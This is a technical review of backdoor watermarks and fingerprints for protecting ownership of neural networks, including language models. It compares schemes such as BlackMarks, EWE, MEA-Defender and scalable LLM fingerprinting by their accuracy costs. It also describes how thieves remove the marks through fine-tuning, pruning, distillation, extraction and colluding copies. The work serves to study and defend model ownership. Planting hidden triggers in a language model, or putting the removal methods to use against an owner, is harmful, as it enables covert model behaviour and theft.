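These figures probably overstate the interference that joint training would cause. Embedding one random-pattern mark in ResNet-50 took about a quarter of a second, while a single pass through the training data took at least 44 seconds. Each embedding can therefore have revisited very little of the ordinary data that would have helped preserve accuracy. In a separate experiment, 50 to 200 parties had their marks embedded in a model they trained together. Training slowed as the number of parties grew, and the final accuracy fell by at most 3.1%.

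### Can a watermark make a model more accurate?

Some designers report that it can. *BlackMarks* (Chen, Rouhani and Koushanfar, 2019) sorts a classifier's classes into two groups, one for 0 and the other for 1, so that each answer to a trigger gives one bit. The triggers are adversarial images, which are pictures from a class in one group altered so that the host model assigns them to a class in the other. The owner fine-tunes the model for 15 epochs, at a tenth of the original learning rate, with a penalty for wrong bits. The penalty's weight, λ, is 0.5 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

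| Dataset | Host model | 20-bit mark | 30-bit mark | 50-bit mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.44% | 99.44% | 99.46% | 99.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.09% | 92.10% | 92.28% | 92.19% |
| ImageNet | 56.39% | 56.28% | 56.31% | 56.36% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to regularisation. A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that keeps a network from overfitting, that is, from learning chance patterns in the training data that do not carry over to new data.

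The one-weight model shows how this could happen. Suppose the best weight for new data is 1, but chance features of the training data put the minimum of the primary loss at 1.1. Adding the watermark loss with λ = 0.05 moves the weight back to 1, which raises the training loss but lowers the loss on new data from 0.01 to zero. If chance had put the minimum at 0.9, the same watermark loss would have moved the weight to 0.81 and raised the loss on new data from 0.01 to 0.036. A watermark can therefore help only if it happens to shift the weight in the direction that corrects the error, which an owner who picks random labels cannot arrange.

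The BlackMarks results are weak evidence that multi-task learning improved the marked models' accuracy. The largest gain on CIFAR-10 is 19 images out of 10,000, and on ImageNet all three marked models were slightly less accurate than the host. There is also no comparison with a host model fine-tuned for the same 15 epochs without a watermark. In a removal test, Chen and colleagues continued training a marked CIFAR-10 model on the primary loss alone, and its accuracy reached 92.34% after 20 epochs and 92.40% after 100. This suggests that the unwatermarked control would also have improved, so more training at a low learning rate could explain the whole gain.

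An advantage of BlackMarks is that each trigger keeps the label of the picture it came from. The watermark therefore teaches the model to classify adversarially altered images correctly, which also helps with the primary task. Under the attack that generates the triggers, the marked CIFAR-10 model classified 56.82% of the altered images correctly, compared with 53.97% for the unmarked host. On MNIST the figures were 77.47% and 59.24%. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for watermarks that teach false labels.

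*DeepHider* (Dai, Mao and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar claim for text models. It adds a second network that shares the host's main layers but has its own input and output layers, which is called hard parameter sharing. The second network learns to recognise texts that begin with a code computed from the owner's secret key. The host learns 100 triggers, which are unaltered training texts relabelled with the class to which the clean model gave the lowest probability. Training alternates between the two networks, switching after every step.

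| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GRU | 88.43% | 90.60% | +2.17 |
| Film reviews | BiLSTM | 90.38% | 90.13% | −0.25 |
| Film reviews | TextCNN | 89.10% | 89.18% | +0.08 |
| News topics | GRU | 88.91% | 89.38% | +0.47 |
| News topics | BiLSTM | 90.18% | 90.56% | +0.38 |
| News topics | TextCNN | 90.60% | 90.78% | +0.18 |

The GRU and BiLSTM networks read a text word by word, and TextCNN scans it in short stretches. Dai and colleagues credit the improvement to the interaction between the host and the second network. Accuracy rose in five of six cases, which is weak evidence, since six fair coin tosses would give at least five heads about 11% of the time. With 5,000 film reviews and 7,600 news items to test on, chance could easily produce every change except the first. That rise, of 2.17 points, is too big to be explained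 by which reviews were in the test. But it comes from only one pair of training runs, and the other two film-review models gained almost nothing from the same treatment.

### Giving the watermark its own layers

*Leveraging Multi-task Learning for Unambiguous and Flexible Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2022) presents MTLSign, the clearest example of a scheme built on the multi-task view. The owner picks secret numbers, turns each into a QR code and labels each code 0 or 1. A private classifier learns to predict the label from the host model's activations, the values its inner layers produce when given the code. Extra regularisers in the loss are meant to preserve the primary task and make the mark harder to remove. Verification needs the activations, so MTLSign requires white-box access and is not a backdoor watermark in the usual sense, but its two tasks compete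 for the shared layers as they do in a backdoor watermark.

Embedding can have very little effect on the host's accuracy. In the Merkle-Sign experiments, Li and colleagues embedded 10,000 MTLSign marks in ResNet-50, the most they tried, without doubling its error on any of four datasets. This may be because each mark used only 20 QR codes, while the last feature layer of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 numbers per image. With that many numbers, a private classifier can usually fit any labelling of 20 images without any change to the host. Such a classifier would still distinguish this host from independently trained networks, whose activations differ, but it would be closer to a fingerprint of the host than to a mark added to it.

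The capacity study by Li and colleagues set a harder test, with a 1,024-bit identity in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. The mark had to remain readable in every altered copy whose accuracy was within a given distance of the unmarked model's. This requires redundancy, so the embedded message must be longer than the identity. All the schemes in this table except MTLSign are backdoors.

| Scheme | Bits needed for copies within 1 point | Accuracy lost to embedding | Bits needed for copies within 3 points | Accuracy lost to embedding |
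|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible pattern on the triggers | 1,500 | 0.130 points | 4,100 | 0.355 points |
| Triggers near class boundaries | 1,450 | 0.124 points | 2,800 | 0.249 points |
| Ordinary training images as triggers | 1,800 | 0.156 points | 5,000 | 0.433 points |
| MTLSign | 1,300 | 0.162 points | 1,900 | 0.237 points |

MTLSign needed the shortest message in both cases, but for copies within one point it reduced accuracy more than any of the backdoors did. Treating the watermark as a separate task did not lower the accuracy loss per bit. The losses rise almost exactly in proportion to the number of bits, more regularly than raw measurements this small would. Li and colleagues interpolated between six message lengths, so the table is better read as trend lines.

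Their appendix also gives a rough prediction for triggers that are ordinary images with wrong labels, which is that the loss of accuracy equals the triggers' share of the training data. The third scheme in the table uses 600 triggers to embed 1,800 bits, so with 50,000 training images the predicted loss is 1.2 points. The measured loss was 0.156 points, about an eighth of that. A network this large can evidently memorise a wrong label for one image without mislabelling many others.

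An owner without access to the activations can attach the private network to the model's final output. Suppose each trigger is a picture with the owner's signature stamped in one of five positions, and the private network has to identify the position from the model's ten class probabilities. The owner trains both networks on the joint loss, releases the model and keeps the private network as a key. Verification then needs only queries that return probabilities. But ten probabilities carry much less information than a layer of activations, and the model's own weights have to produce different probabilities for the five positions. The shared weights therefore hold more of the watermark than with MTLSign, so the risk to accuracy is greater.

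### Separate tasks are easier to pull apart

Keeping the two tasks separate protects accuracy, but it can also make the watermark easier to remove. *ClearMark* (2023) describes a scheme that runs a network in reverse, using the same weights. The owner feeds a secret key into the output end and trains the reversed network to produce a secret image. If the key's values lie outside the range of ordinary outputs, the network handles the two tasks separately, and a thief can remove the watermark with little effect on the main task. The scheme therefore makes the two ranges overlap to tie the tasks together.

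The toy models show two ways to lose a watermark. In the two-weight model, fine-tuning on ordinary data changes nothing, because the primary loss is already zero and does not depend on v. But a thief who finds v can set it to zero and erase the watermark without affecting the primary task. In the one-weight model, ordinary fine-tuning is enough to remove the watermark, because it pulls w back to 1, which also improves the primary task. A watermark that conflicts with the primary task therefore harms that task and is easy to remove. To be both harmless and durable, a watermark has to use the weights that the primary task needs, at values that suit both tasks.

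*On the Weaknesses of Backdoor-based Model Watermarks* (2024) argues that predicted labels carry too little information for a robust mark that doesn't reduce accuracy. In the capacity study, Li and colleagues tried to make the mark more durable by adding a loss term that trains the model to give the right answers to slightly altered triggers as well. For copies within one point of the unmarked model, this increased the accuracy drop from 0.130 to 0.236 points for the visible-pattern backdoor and from 0.162 to 0.233 for MTLSign. When they instead left the model as it was, queried it with 100 altered versions of the triggers and took a majority vote, the drops were slightly smaller than the original ones, at 0.121 and 0.156, because the message could be shorter.

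## Measured accuracy when triggers are unrelated to the task

The two-weight model suggests that a trigger that looks nothing like an ordinary input should do little harm to accuracy. The first backdoor watermarks mostly used such triggers, and the watermarked models lost almost no accuracy in the original tests. In most later experiments, the loss was between zero and one percentage point. The loss is larger when the embedding method includes extra training to make the watermark harder to remove.

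### The experiments of 2018

Adi and colleagues reported "no noticeable impact" on the primary task. They used 100 abstract pictures as triggers and trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | No watermark | Trained from scratch with triggers | Triggers added by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
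| CIFAR-10 | 93.42% | 93.81% | 93.65% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.01% | 73.67% | 73.62% |
| ImageNet | 66.64% | 66.51% | – |

Every marked network gave all 100 secret answers. Both marked networks scored higher than the unmarked one on CIFAR-10, and both scored lower on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet the marked network scored 0.13 points lower than the unmarked one, but 0.10 points higher when the true class could be anywhere in the network's top five guesses. With only one figure per setting, differences this small could be chance.

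In the same year, Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking*, proposed three kinds of trigger and reported that accuracy on ordinary inputs did not suffer on two image datasets. Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, describe how the three work:

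- For a logo trigger, the owner puts the same text or symbol at the same place on some of the training pictures and gives them all one label.
- For a noise trigger, the owner adds one fixed pattern of random noise instead.
- For an unrelated-image trigger, the owner takes pictures from a different domain, much as Adi and colleagues did.

Logo and noise triggers are only partly unrelated to the task. A logo trigger is still a training photograph with a logo added, and the network has to ignore what the photograph shows. From these triggers, the network also learns a rule that applies to any picture with the logo on it, whereas the abstract pictures are a fixed list to memorise.

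### What later measurements found

The 2018 networks are small by current standards, and each team tested its own scheme. *SoK* (Lukas, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) ran the same tests on eleven watermarks, including the abstract pictures and all three of Molloy and colleagues' triggers, using a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Embedding reduced accuracy by about one percentage point on both datasets, more than twice the largest loss in Adi and colleagues' table. The one clear exception was DeepSigns, which stores a message in the activations of the inner layers and lost more than three points on ImageNet. A 2026 comparison by Hu and colleagues found smaller drops, of 0.4 to 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, for the 2018 schemes.

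The persistence evaluation by Ngo and colleagues tests the type of trigger separately from the method of embedding. They trained ResNet-18 on about 35,000 CIFAR-10 images and kept another 15,000 for fine-tuning. Each marked model learned 200 triggers of one type: pictures with added noise, pictures with text on them, photographs of house numbers from another dataset, or adversarial images. In some runs every trigger had the label "airplane", and in others the labels varied.

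They combined these triggers with five embedding methods. One was the plain joint training of Adi and colleagues. ROWBACK changes which layers it trains between iterations to spread the mark through the whole network. "Certified" is the watermark based on random smoothing of the weights. APP trains the network so that nearby weight settings also carry the mark. The entangled watermark forces triggers and ordinary images to share features. The unmarked network's accuracy was 87.86%.

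| Embedding method | Accuracy with house-number triggers | Change in points | Range of change over all trigger types and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint training | 87.54% | −0.32 | −0.41 to +0.20 |
| APP | 87.85% | −0.01 | −0.80 to +0.14 |
| Certified | 87.40% | −0.46 | −1.37 to +0.30 |
| ROWBACK | 85.56% | −2.30 | −2.66 to −1.99 |
| Entangled | 82.11% | −5.75 | −5.78 to −5.55 |

The watermarking method affected accuracy far more than the choice of trigger. The entangled watermark lowered accuracy by 5.5 to 5.8 points, whether its triggers were house numbers or noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. With plain joint training, the eight marked networks averaged 87.66%, 0.20 points below the unmarked one. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.22 points, so the whole gap could be due to an unusually good run of the single unmarked network.

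Ngo and colleagues repeated the tests on a small vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Plain joint training appeared to raise its accuracy. The unmarked transformer scored 77.06%, and all eight marked ones scored between 78.36% and 80.19%. Training on 200 house numbers labelled "airplane" is unlikely to have taught the network anything about cats and lorries. More likely, the unmarked run was a poor one, or the extra trigger batches changed the course of training in some way that helped. Whatever the reason, a baseline that can be two points off can't be used to measure a loss of a few tenths of a point.

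### From scratch or by fine-tuning

Adding a watermark by fine-tuning a trained model seems to reduce accuracy slightly more than training with the watermark from scratch, though the evidence is thin. In Adi and colleagues' table, the fine-tuned networks scored 0.16 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 points lower on CIFAR-100 than those trained from scratch, differences well within chance. Hua and Teoh's ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.86 points on CIFAR-100. Lukas and colleagues also added watermarks to networks that had already finished training, and found losses of about one point. Ngo and colleagues used the same kind of joint training from scratch and found a loss of about 0.2 points.

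These studies used different networks and training schedules, so the comparison is only suggestive. One plausible explanation is that Lukas and colleagues used early stopping, which ends training once further progress is small. Fine-tuning that stops too soon can reduce accuracy on the primary task.

The number of triggers also affects accuracy, but only slightly at the scale of these experiments. Even the 500 or so triggers in Li and colleagues' capacity study reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 points. Adi and colleagues got worse results when a batch contained more than two triggers. They suspect the cause is the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal signals using running averages over recent batches. More triggers in a batch would influence those averages more and slow convergence.

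The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, has its clearest effect after embedding. Adi and colleagues started training at a rate of 0.1, cut it tenfold twice, and ran their fine-tuning attacks at the final rate of 0.001. The watermarks survived, but an attacker could choose a higher rate. Ngo and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 epochs at each of three rates, the highest ten times the lowest. All five watermarks faded, and none was consistently the most durable.

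### Why the losses are small

Large networks have spare capacity, and it also helps that unrelated triggers have unusual features. A network's features group photographs of cats together and photographs of lorries elsewhere, while an abstract swirl probably lands where there are few photographs. Training can bend the class boundaries around the swirl without misclassifying any photographs, so the network learns the trigger as an isolated exception.

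A mislabelled photograph of a cat is harder to learn because it resembles correctly labelled ones. The network has to learn the wrong label for a small region of inputs around it, and a new photograph of a cat might fall in that region and be misclassified.

Adi and colleagues took a network already watermarked with 100 abstract images and embedded a second set of 100, as a pirate might do to claim the model. The first set survived, and further fine-tuning hardly affected it but badly damaged the second set. The two sets evidently did not compete for the same capacity.

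A watermark can alter how a network processes ordinary inputs without measurably changing its accuracy. Shafieinejad and colleagues trained many MNIST networks with and without watermarks, and recorded each network's first-layer weights and its average activations on ordinary images. A classifier trained on these records could tell marked networks from unmarked ones for all three types of trigger they tried, so anyone with white-box access may be able to detect the difference.

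### Why the same isolation helps a thief

If a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs does not depend on its trigger responses, removing them does not reduce that accuracy. Model extraction tends not to copy these responses, because ordinary queries do not include the triggers. Shafieinejad and colleagues needed only 20,000 to 30,000 queries to copy a network with more than a million parameters, and the copy gave the trigger responses no more often than chance.

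Ngo and colleagues also extracted copies of their marked networks by querying them with the original training images. A copy of the plain jointly trained ResNet-18 gave the planted answer to none of the noise triggers, 1.5% of the text triggers and 18% of the house numbers. Even the 18% is weak evidence of copying, because it is only slightly above the 14.85% threshold that Lukas and colleagues set for unrelated-image triggers after testing 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks. An unmarked network should exceed that threshold about one time in 20.

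The copies of the transformers kept far more of the planted answers to house numbers, 96.5% with APP and 87.5% with the certified watermark. Every trigger in this test had the label "airplane", so a network without the watermark would also score well if it happened to call most house numbers airplanes.

A thief who has the weights can remove the watermark more quickly. Shafieinejad and colleagues' white-box attack first continues training with a penalty on large weights, which favours simpler functions. The penalty discourages isolated exceptions such as the watermark's triggers, because each uses some of the network's complexity and helps with nothing else. This step also lowers ordinary accuracy slightly, so the attack then fine-tunes the network to recover it. The stolen network supplies the labels for both steps, so the thief needs pictures of the right general kind but no labelled data.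 In Lukas and colleagues' tests, none of the eleven watermarks withstood every attack, and combinations of attacks removed all of them. A removal counted as successful if it lowered the model's accuracy by no more than five points.

Isolation can protect the mark against ordinary fine-tuning, as it did in the two-weight model. Adi and colleagues fine-tuned their marked ImageNet network on ImageNet, and it kept all 100 secret answers. After they retrained it for CIFAR-10 and put the original output layer back, it still gave 24 of them. An unmarked network choosing among 1,000 classes would be expected to give none.

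Ngo and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried to revive faded marks by retraining on the original data. House-number triggers recovered most reliably, and on ResNet-18 they recovered to some extent at all three fine-tuning rates. Text triggers recovered least and sometimes got worse. The researchers attribute this to pictures with text sharing most of their features with ordinary pictures, so that any further training disturbs the mark. Retraining on the original data did not revive the mark in extracted copies, whose weights had never held it.

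Mixing one batch of original training images into every two batches of fine-tuning data slowed the watermark's fading in ResNet-18 with noise and house-number triggers. It helped the entangled watermark most and did nothing for the transformer. Triggers that all had one label usually lasted longer than triggers with varied labels, but they give weaker proof of ownership.

### A mark that the model cannot do without

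Null embedding, a 2020 design, ties the watermark to the primary task to resist piracy, where a thief adds a second watermark to a stolen model. The owner picks a small block of pixels, 6 by 6 in a 32-by-32 picture, and sets each pixel to either 2,000 or −2,000, far outside the ordinary range of 0 to 255. A bit pattern computed from the owner's digital signature determines which value each pixel gets. The stamped pictures keep their correct labels, so the network has to learn to ignore the pattern. The original design also assigned a wrong label to pictures stamped with the inverse pattern. To check a suspect model, the owner stamps a set of pictures and sees whether the model still classifies them correctly.

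An unmarked network fails this test on CIFAR-10 because extreme values dominate its calculations. A marked network's ordinary classification is built around the pattern, and a pirate who tries to train in a different pattern breaks that classification.

Null embedding's weakness is that it can reduce accuracy by up to 1.5%. In *Extending Null Embedding for Deep Neural Network (DNN) Watermarking* (2025), Altınay, İşler and Erkin tried to reduce this loss. They reasoned that a square block can hide an important part of the picture, so they tried four other arrangements of about the same number of pixels. They also stopped using wrong labels. They added stamped copies of a tenth of the training pictures to the training set and trained five networks for each arrangement.

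| Pattern | CIFAR-10 accuracy (± standard deviation) | Stamped pictures classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.91 ± 0.19% | 12.14% |
| Square (the original) | 82.44 ± 0.39% | 96.67% |
| Scattered at random | 82.61 ± 0.20% | 66.48% |
| Along the top and left edges | 82.60 ± 0.30% | 99.50% |
| Circle | 83.01 ± 0.27% | 95.50% |
| Triangle | 82.79 ± 0.17% | 99.44% |

The square lost 0.47 points, about 2.4 times the standard error of the difference, so the loss is probably real, though it is only about a third of the loss that prompted the work. The circle and triangle came within roughly one standard error of the unmarked network. Altınay and colleagues prefer the triangle, which combines a small loss with reliable verification. With five runs each and four shapes to choose from, its lead over the square could be partly due to chance. They also reported each network's accuracy at the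 epoch where it scored highest on the same 10,000 pictures, which slightly inflates all the figures.

The watermark barely changed accuracy on MNIST, where the five marked versions scored between 99.38% and 99.44%, against 99.42% for the unmarked one. But the unmarked networks also classified 95.15% of the stamped digits correctly, with a standard deviation of 4.37 points. The suggested threshold for claiming ownership is 99%, less than one standard deviation above that average. On a task this easy, classifying stamped digits correctly is therefore weak evidence of ownership.

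### Fingerprints in language models

A backdoor watermark in a language model is a secret prompt with a fixed reply. Researchers usually call the pair a fingerprint and the prompt its key. In an early example, Instructional Fingerprinting (2024), Xu and colleagues fine-tuned 11 language models on a few secret prompts and reported that the models' normal behaviour did not change.

A handful of fingerprints is often too few, since proving ownership can use them up. An owner who gives copies to several companies may also want a different set in each copy, to find out which company leaked. If three of the companies compare their copies, they can spot the fingerprints that differ and refuse to answer them. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* that an owner with 2,048 copies can still catch such a group almost every time by giving each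 copy a random, overlapping selection of about 500 fingerprints from a pool of more than 2,048.

One experiment measured how many fingerprints Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, could hold before its score fell on OpenLLM, a standard set of benchmarks. Each fingerprint paired a 16-token key with a one-token reply. For comparison, the experiment included two designs from 2024 that used a random token as the reply.

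The model's score fell least when the key was a string of random tokens. These keys are so unlike normal prompts that memorising them leaves useful behaviour alone. They also survived later fine-tuning better than English keys with random replies, but a company running a stolen model can refuse to answer gibberish. An English sentence avoids that problem because it looks like any other query, but the score then dropped significantly after 256 fingerprints. The model has already learned how English sentences tend to continue, and a random reply contradicts that. Apart from the fully random strings, keys that were less like normal text did more harm than plain English ones.

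Nasery and colleagues kept the English keys and changed the replies. For each key, they ranked the possible next tokens by the probability the original model gave them, set aside the most probable ones until these added up to 80%, and picked the reply at random from the next three. These replies make sense as continuations, but the model would rarely choose them. On average, the original model gave them a probability of 1.4%. A token drawn at random from Llama's vocabulary of about 128,000 would average less than 0.001%, so training has much less to change than it would with random replies.

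They also limit the damage during fine-tuning in two ways. After each training step, they move the weights three quarters of the way back to the original model's. They also take a quarter of the training data from text that the original model wrote. The table shows the effect of both measures with 1,024 fingerprints. The last column gives the share of fingerprints that survived further fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of instructions and answers.

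| Reply to an English key | Protective measures | OpenLLM score | Fingerprints surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
| Random token | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Sensible but uncommon token | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Sensible but uncommon token | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Changing the reply raised the score by 14.5 points without the protective measures and by 5.3 points with them. Both effects are much larger than any in the image experiments with plain joint training. A thousand contradictions of ordinary English are evidently much harder for a model to learn than 100 swirls. The better replies also lasted longer. The protective measures traded durability for accuracy, adding 3.1 points to the score but cutting the share of surviving fingerprints from 97.1% to 77%.

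With both improvements, the model could hold 24,576 fingerprints without a significant drop in its score. The drop was also small for versions of Llama with one and three billion parameters. A smaller share of fingerprints survived fine-tuning as their number grew, because the protective measures leave less room to make each reply highly probable. When the model held 8,192, more than 60% survived, or about 5,000.

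Sensible replies have a cost of their own, since an unrelated model is more likely to give one by chance. Nasery and colleagues bound this risk. If the owner picks each reply at random from k candidates, any unrelated model matches it with probability at most 1/k. The chance that more than m of M fingerprints match is then at most

exp(−(2/M) · (m − M/k)²).

With three candidates and ten fingerprints, the false-alarm risk is at most 1.3% if the threshold is eight matches. With 100 fingerprints and a threshold of 77, the risk is below 10⁻¹⁶. The owner can therefore use replies that barely disturb the model and add more fingerprints to make up for the weaker evidence.

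## Measured accuracy when triggers resemble the task's own inputs

A copy made by model extraction rarely inherits a mark whose triggers are unrelated to the task. To make the mark carry over, designers tie it to features the model needs for its primary task. They build triggers from the task's own inputs, or train the network to process triggers and ordinary inputs in a similar way. On CIFAR-10, the measured effect of these schemes on accuracy ranges from a small gain to a loss of almost 18 points.

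### Why sharing weights is not enough

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, show the problem with a tiny network. Its inputs are two numbers, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and it should answer 1 when they add up to more than 1. The trigger is any input with x₂ = −1, and the secret answer is also 1. One network that does both jobs computes

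σ(R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1).

R turns negative numbers into zero, and the network answers 1 when the sum inside σ is positive. For ordinary inputs the sum simplifies to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the correct rule. For a trigger it is just x₁, so the network gives the secret answer. Both calculations use the third term.

A thief who sends only ordinary inputs and trains a copy on the replies ends up with

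σ(0.96R(x₁) + 0.54R(x₂) + 0.54R(x₂) − 1).

This rule is nearly right for ordinary inputs. For a trigger, though, the sum is at most −0.04, so the copy outputs 0 and loses the watermark. The two tasks shared a neuron, but nothing in the thief's data favoured the owner's function over any other that matches it between 0 and 1.

In a real network, the main task and the watermark task may not share neurons. Jia and colleagues trained a network with 32 hidden neurons on MNIST, using a white square in the corner as the trigger, and found that largely different neurons responded to digits with and without the square.

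### Entangled Watermark Embedding

Their remedy, Entangled Watermark Embedding (EWE), makes the network represent triggers in the same way as real images of the class whose label they carry. The owner stamps a pattern on images of one class, such as the digit 1, and labels them as another, such as 9. The method measures how well the triggers mix with real 9s using the soft nearest neighbour loss:

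SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σ e^(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ e^(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

Here xᵢ is the network's internal representation of image i. The upper sum runs over other images j in the same group (triggers or real 9s), the lower sum over all other images k, and T sets how much distant images count. If two groups of equal size lie far apart, the fraction is 1 for every image and the loss is 0. If they mix thoroughly, the fraction is about a half and the loss is about 0.69.

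The owner wants a high value, so it enters the training loss with a minus sign:

L = L_CE − κ Σ SNNL, summed over the network's layers.

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, and κ sets how strongly training pushes the groups together. The owner trains on several ordinary batches with κ set to zero, then on one batch that mixes triggers with real images of the target class.

Jia and colleagues extracted copies of their marked networks in six settings. After subtracting the rate for an unmarked network, the copies gave the secret answer to 38% of triggers on average, compared with 6% for an ordinary backdoor. Pruning could bring the rate below 20% only by lowering the copy's accuracy by more than 40 percentage points.

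Accuracy was 0.81 points lower on average than in networks that carried an ordinary backdoor, so the figure excludes any accuracy already lost to that backdoor. Most of the average comes from one setting, a ResNet trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, which lost 3.31 points. The other five settings lost about 0.3 on average. Jia and colleagues expected trouble with ResNets because each block passes its input straight through to its output, which keeps triggers and real images apart. Forcing the two together can make the network misclassify real images. For the CIFAR networks they used house numbers as triggers, so the triggers resembled the task's inputs only inside the network.

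### MEA-Defender

*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) builds its triggers from the task's own pictures. It pastes a car onto the right half of an aeroplane picture and labels the result "bird". A thief who wants a working classifier has to query the model with cars, aeroplanes and birds, and so collects information about all three classes used in the watermark.

Training combines four losses. The first is the ordinary training loss. The second teaches the network to label the composites "bird". The third keeps the network's output on a composite close, in KL divergence, to its outputs on cars and on aeroplanes. The fourth uses cars and aeroplanes combined in other ways and labelled as one or the other, so that only the owner's way of combining them triggers the watermark.

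These aims conflict, as Lv and colleagues acknowledge. The second loss pulls a composite towards "bird", while the third pulls it towards the two classes it came from. Fixed weights did not balance the losses well, so they used an algorithm that recalculates the weights α as training proceeds, by minimising

‖Σ αᵢ∇lᵢ‖², with every αᵢ positive and all of them adding up to 1.

A step against the resulting gradient lowers every loss at once, if such a step exists. If none exists, the combined gradient is zero and progress stops. In the one-weight model with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², this happens at every point between −1 and 1, including points where the primary loss is still high. The algorithm does not prioritize the primary task, which may help explain the large drops in accuracy that other teams measured.

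The third loss helps the mark survive copying. With it, a copy of a CIFAR-10 network gave the secret answer to 76.20% of triggers, up from 26.95% without it. The marked network's own accuracy fell from 82.50% to 81.07%. The mark did not survive when the thief saw only predicted labels instead of probabilities.

### Twenty networks per setting

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024, revised 2026), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, compared these schemes with older ones and with their own, TOPMark. They trained 20 networks for each combination of watermark and dataset. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-34 pretrained on ImageNet for Caltech-101, which has larger photographs.

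| Watermark | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Caltech-101 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.6% | 75.6% | 96.2% |
| Logos (2018) | 94.2% | 74.6% | 96.2% |
| Abstract pictures (2018) | 94.1% | 74.6% | 96.3% |
| Random smoothing | 92.4% | 72.2% | 95.4% |
| EWE | 91.5% | 69.2% | 82.0% |
| MEA-Defender | 76.9% | 59.9% | – |
| Class-feature Watermark | 93.7% | 73.4% | 91.8% |
| TOPMark | 94.6% | 75.6% | 96.1% |

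EWE lost 3.1 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 6.4 on CIFAR-100 and 14.2 on Caltech-101. MEA-Defender lost 17.7 on CIFAR-10 and 15.7 on CIFAR-100. With 20 runs each, these gaps are too large to be due to chance.

Hu and colleagues then attacked every network with fine-tuning, distillation and two kinds of pruning, giving the thief 20% of the training data. Fine-pruning removes the least active 40% of the filters in one late layer, then fine-tunes the network. Adversarial pruning removes 20% of the neurons, chosen for their sensitivity to small disturbances. The researchers counted a mark as surviving if the attacked network gave the secret answers more often than a threshold that at most one of 20 unmarked networks exceeds.

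The next table shows how many of the 20 marks survived on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Caltech-101, in that order. The adversarial pruning results cover only the first two datasets.

| Watermark | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Adversarial pruning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logos | 1, 0, 16 | 20, 20, 20 | 0, 0 | 2, 4, 11 |
| Abstract pictures | 4, 8, 15 | 20, 20, 20 | 19, 9 | 4, 13, 10 |
| Random smoothing, checked by queries | 9, 2, 20 | 18, 20, 20 | 19, 0 | 9, 0, 20 |
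| Random smoothing, checked in the weights | 20, 20, 10 | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 12, 13, 20 |
| EWE | 12, 20, 15 | 19, 20, 18 | 20, 10 | 16, 20, 7 |
| MEA-Defender | 20, 20, – | 20, 20, – | 0, 0 | 20, 0, – |
| Class-feature Watermark | 20, 20, 20 | 11, 17, 0 | 18, 9 | 20, 20, 20 |
| TOPMark | 20, 20, 19 | 20, 20, 20 | 20, 20 | 20, 20, 20 |

Giving up accuracy does not reliably make a watermark more resistant. Across the eight tests on the CIFAR datasets, EWE survived in 137 of 160 cases and MEA-Defender in 100. Abstract pictures survived in 97 and lowered accuracy by one point or less. MEA-Defender's failure under distillation on CIFAR-100 is partly due to the test, which gave the thief a fifth of the data, whereas Lv and colleagues assumed a thief with plenty of queries.

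### Why the teams' figures differ

*Class-feature Watermark* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues), *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues) and *ComMark*, which all propose rival schemes, also measure EWE or MEA-Defender on CIFAR-10.

| Measured by | Unmarked network | EWE | MEA-Defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 85.82% (with an ordinary backdoor) | 85.41% | – |
| Lv and colleagues | – | – | 83.57% |
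| Yang and colleagues | 85.12% for EWE, 84.26% for MEA-Defender | 80.98% | 83.44% |
| *ComMark* | 89.79% | – | 88.89% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 93.55% | 91.98% | 85.93% |
| Hu and colleagues | 94.6% | 91.5% | 76.9% |

The original version of EWE lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.41 points, but its mark was weak. The marked network gave the secret answer to 26% of triggers, after subtracting the unmarked network's rate. Xiao and colleagues' version gave it to 99.88% of triggers, without that subtraction, and lowered accuracy by 1.57 points. The stronger mark probably accounts for part of the larger loss.

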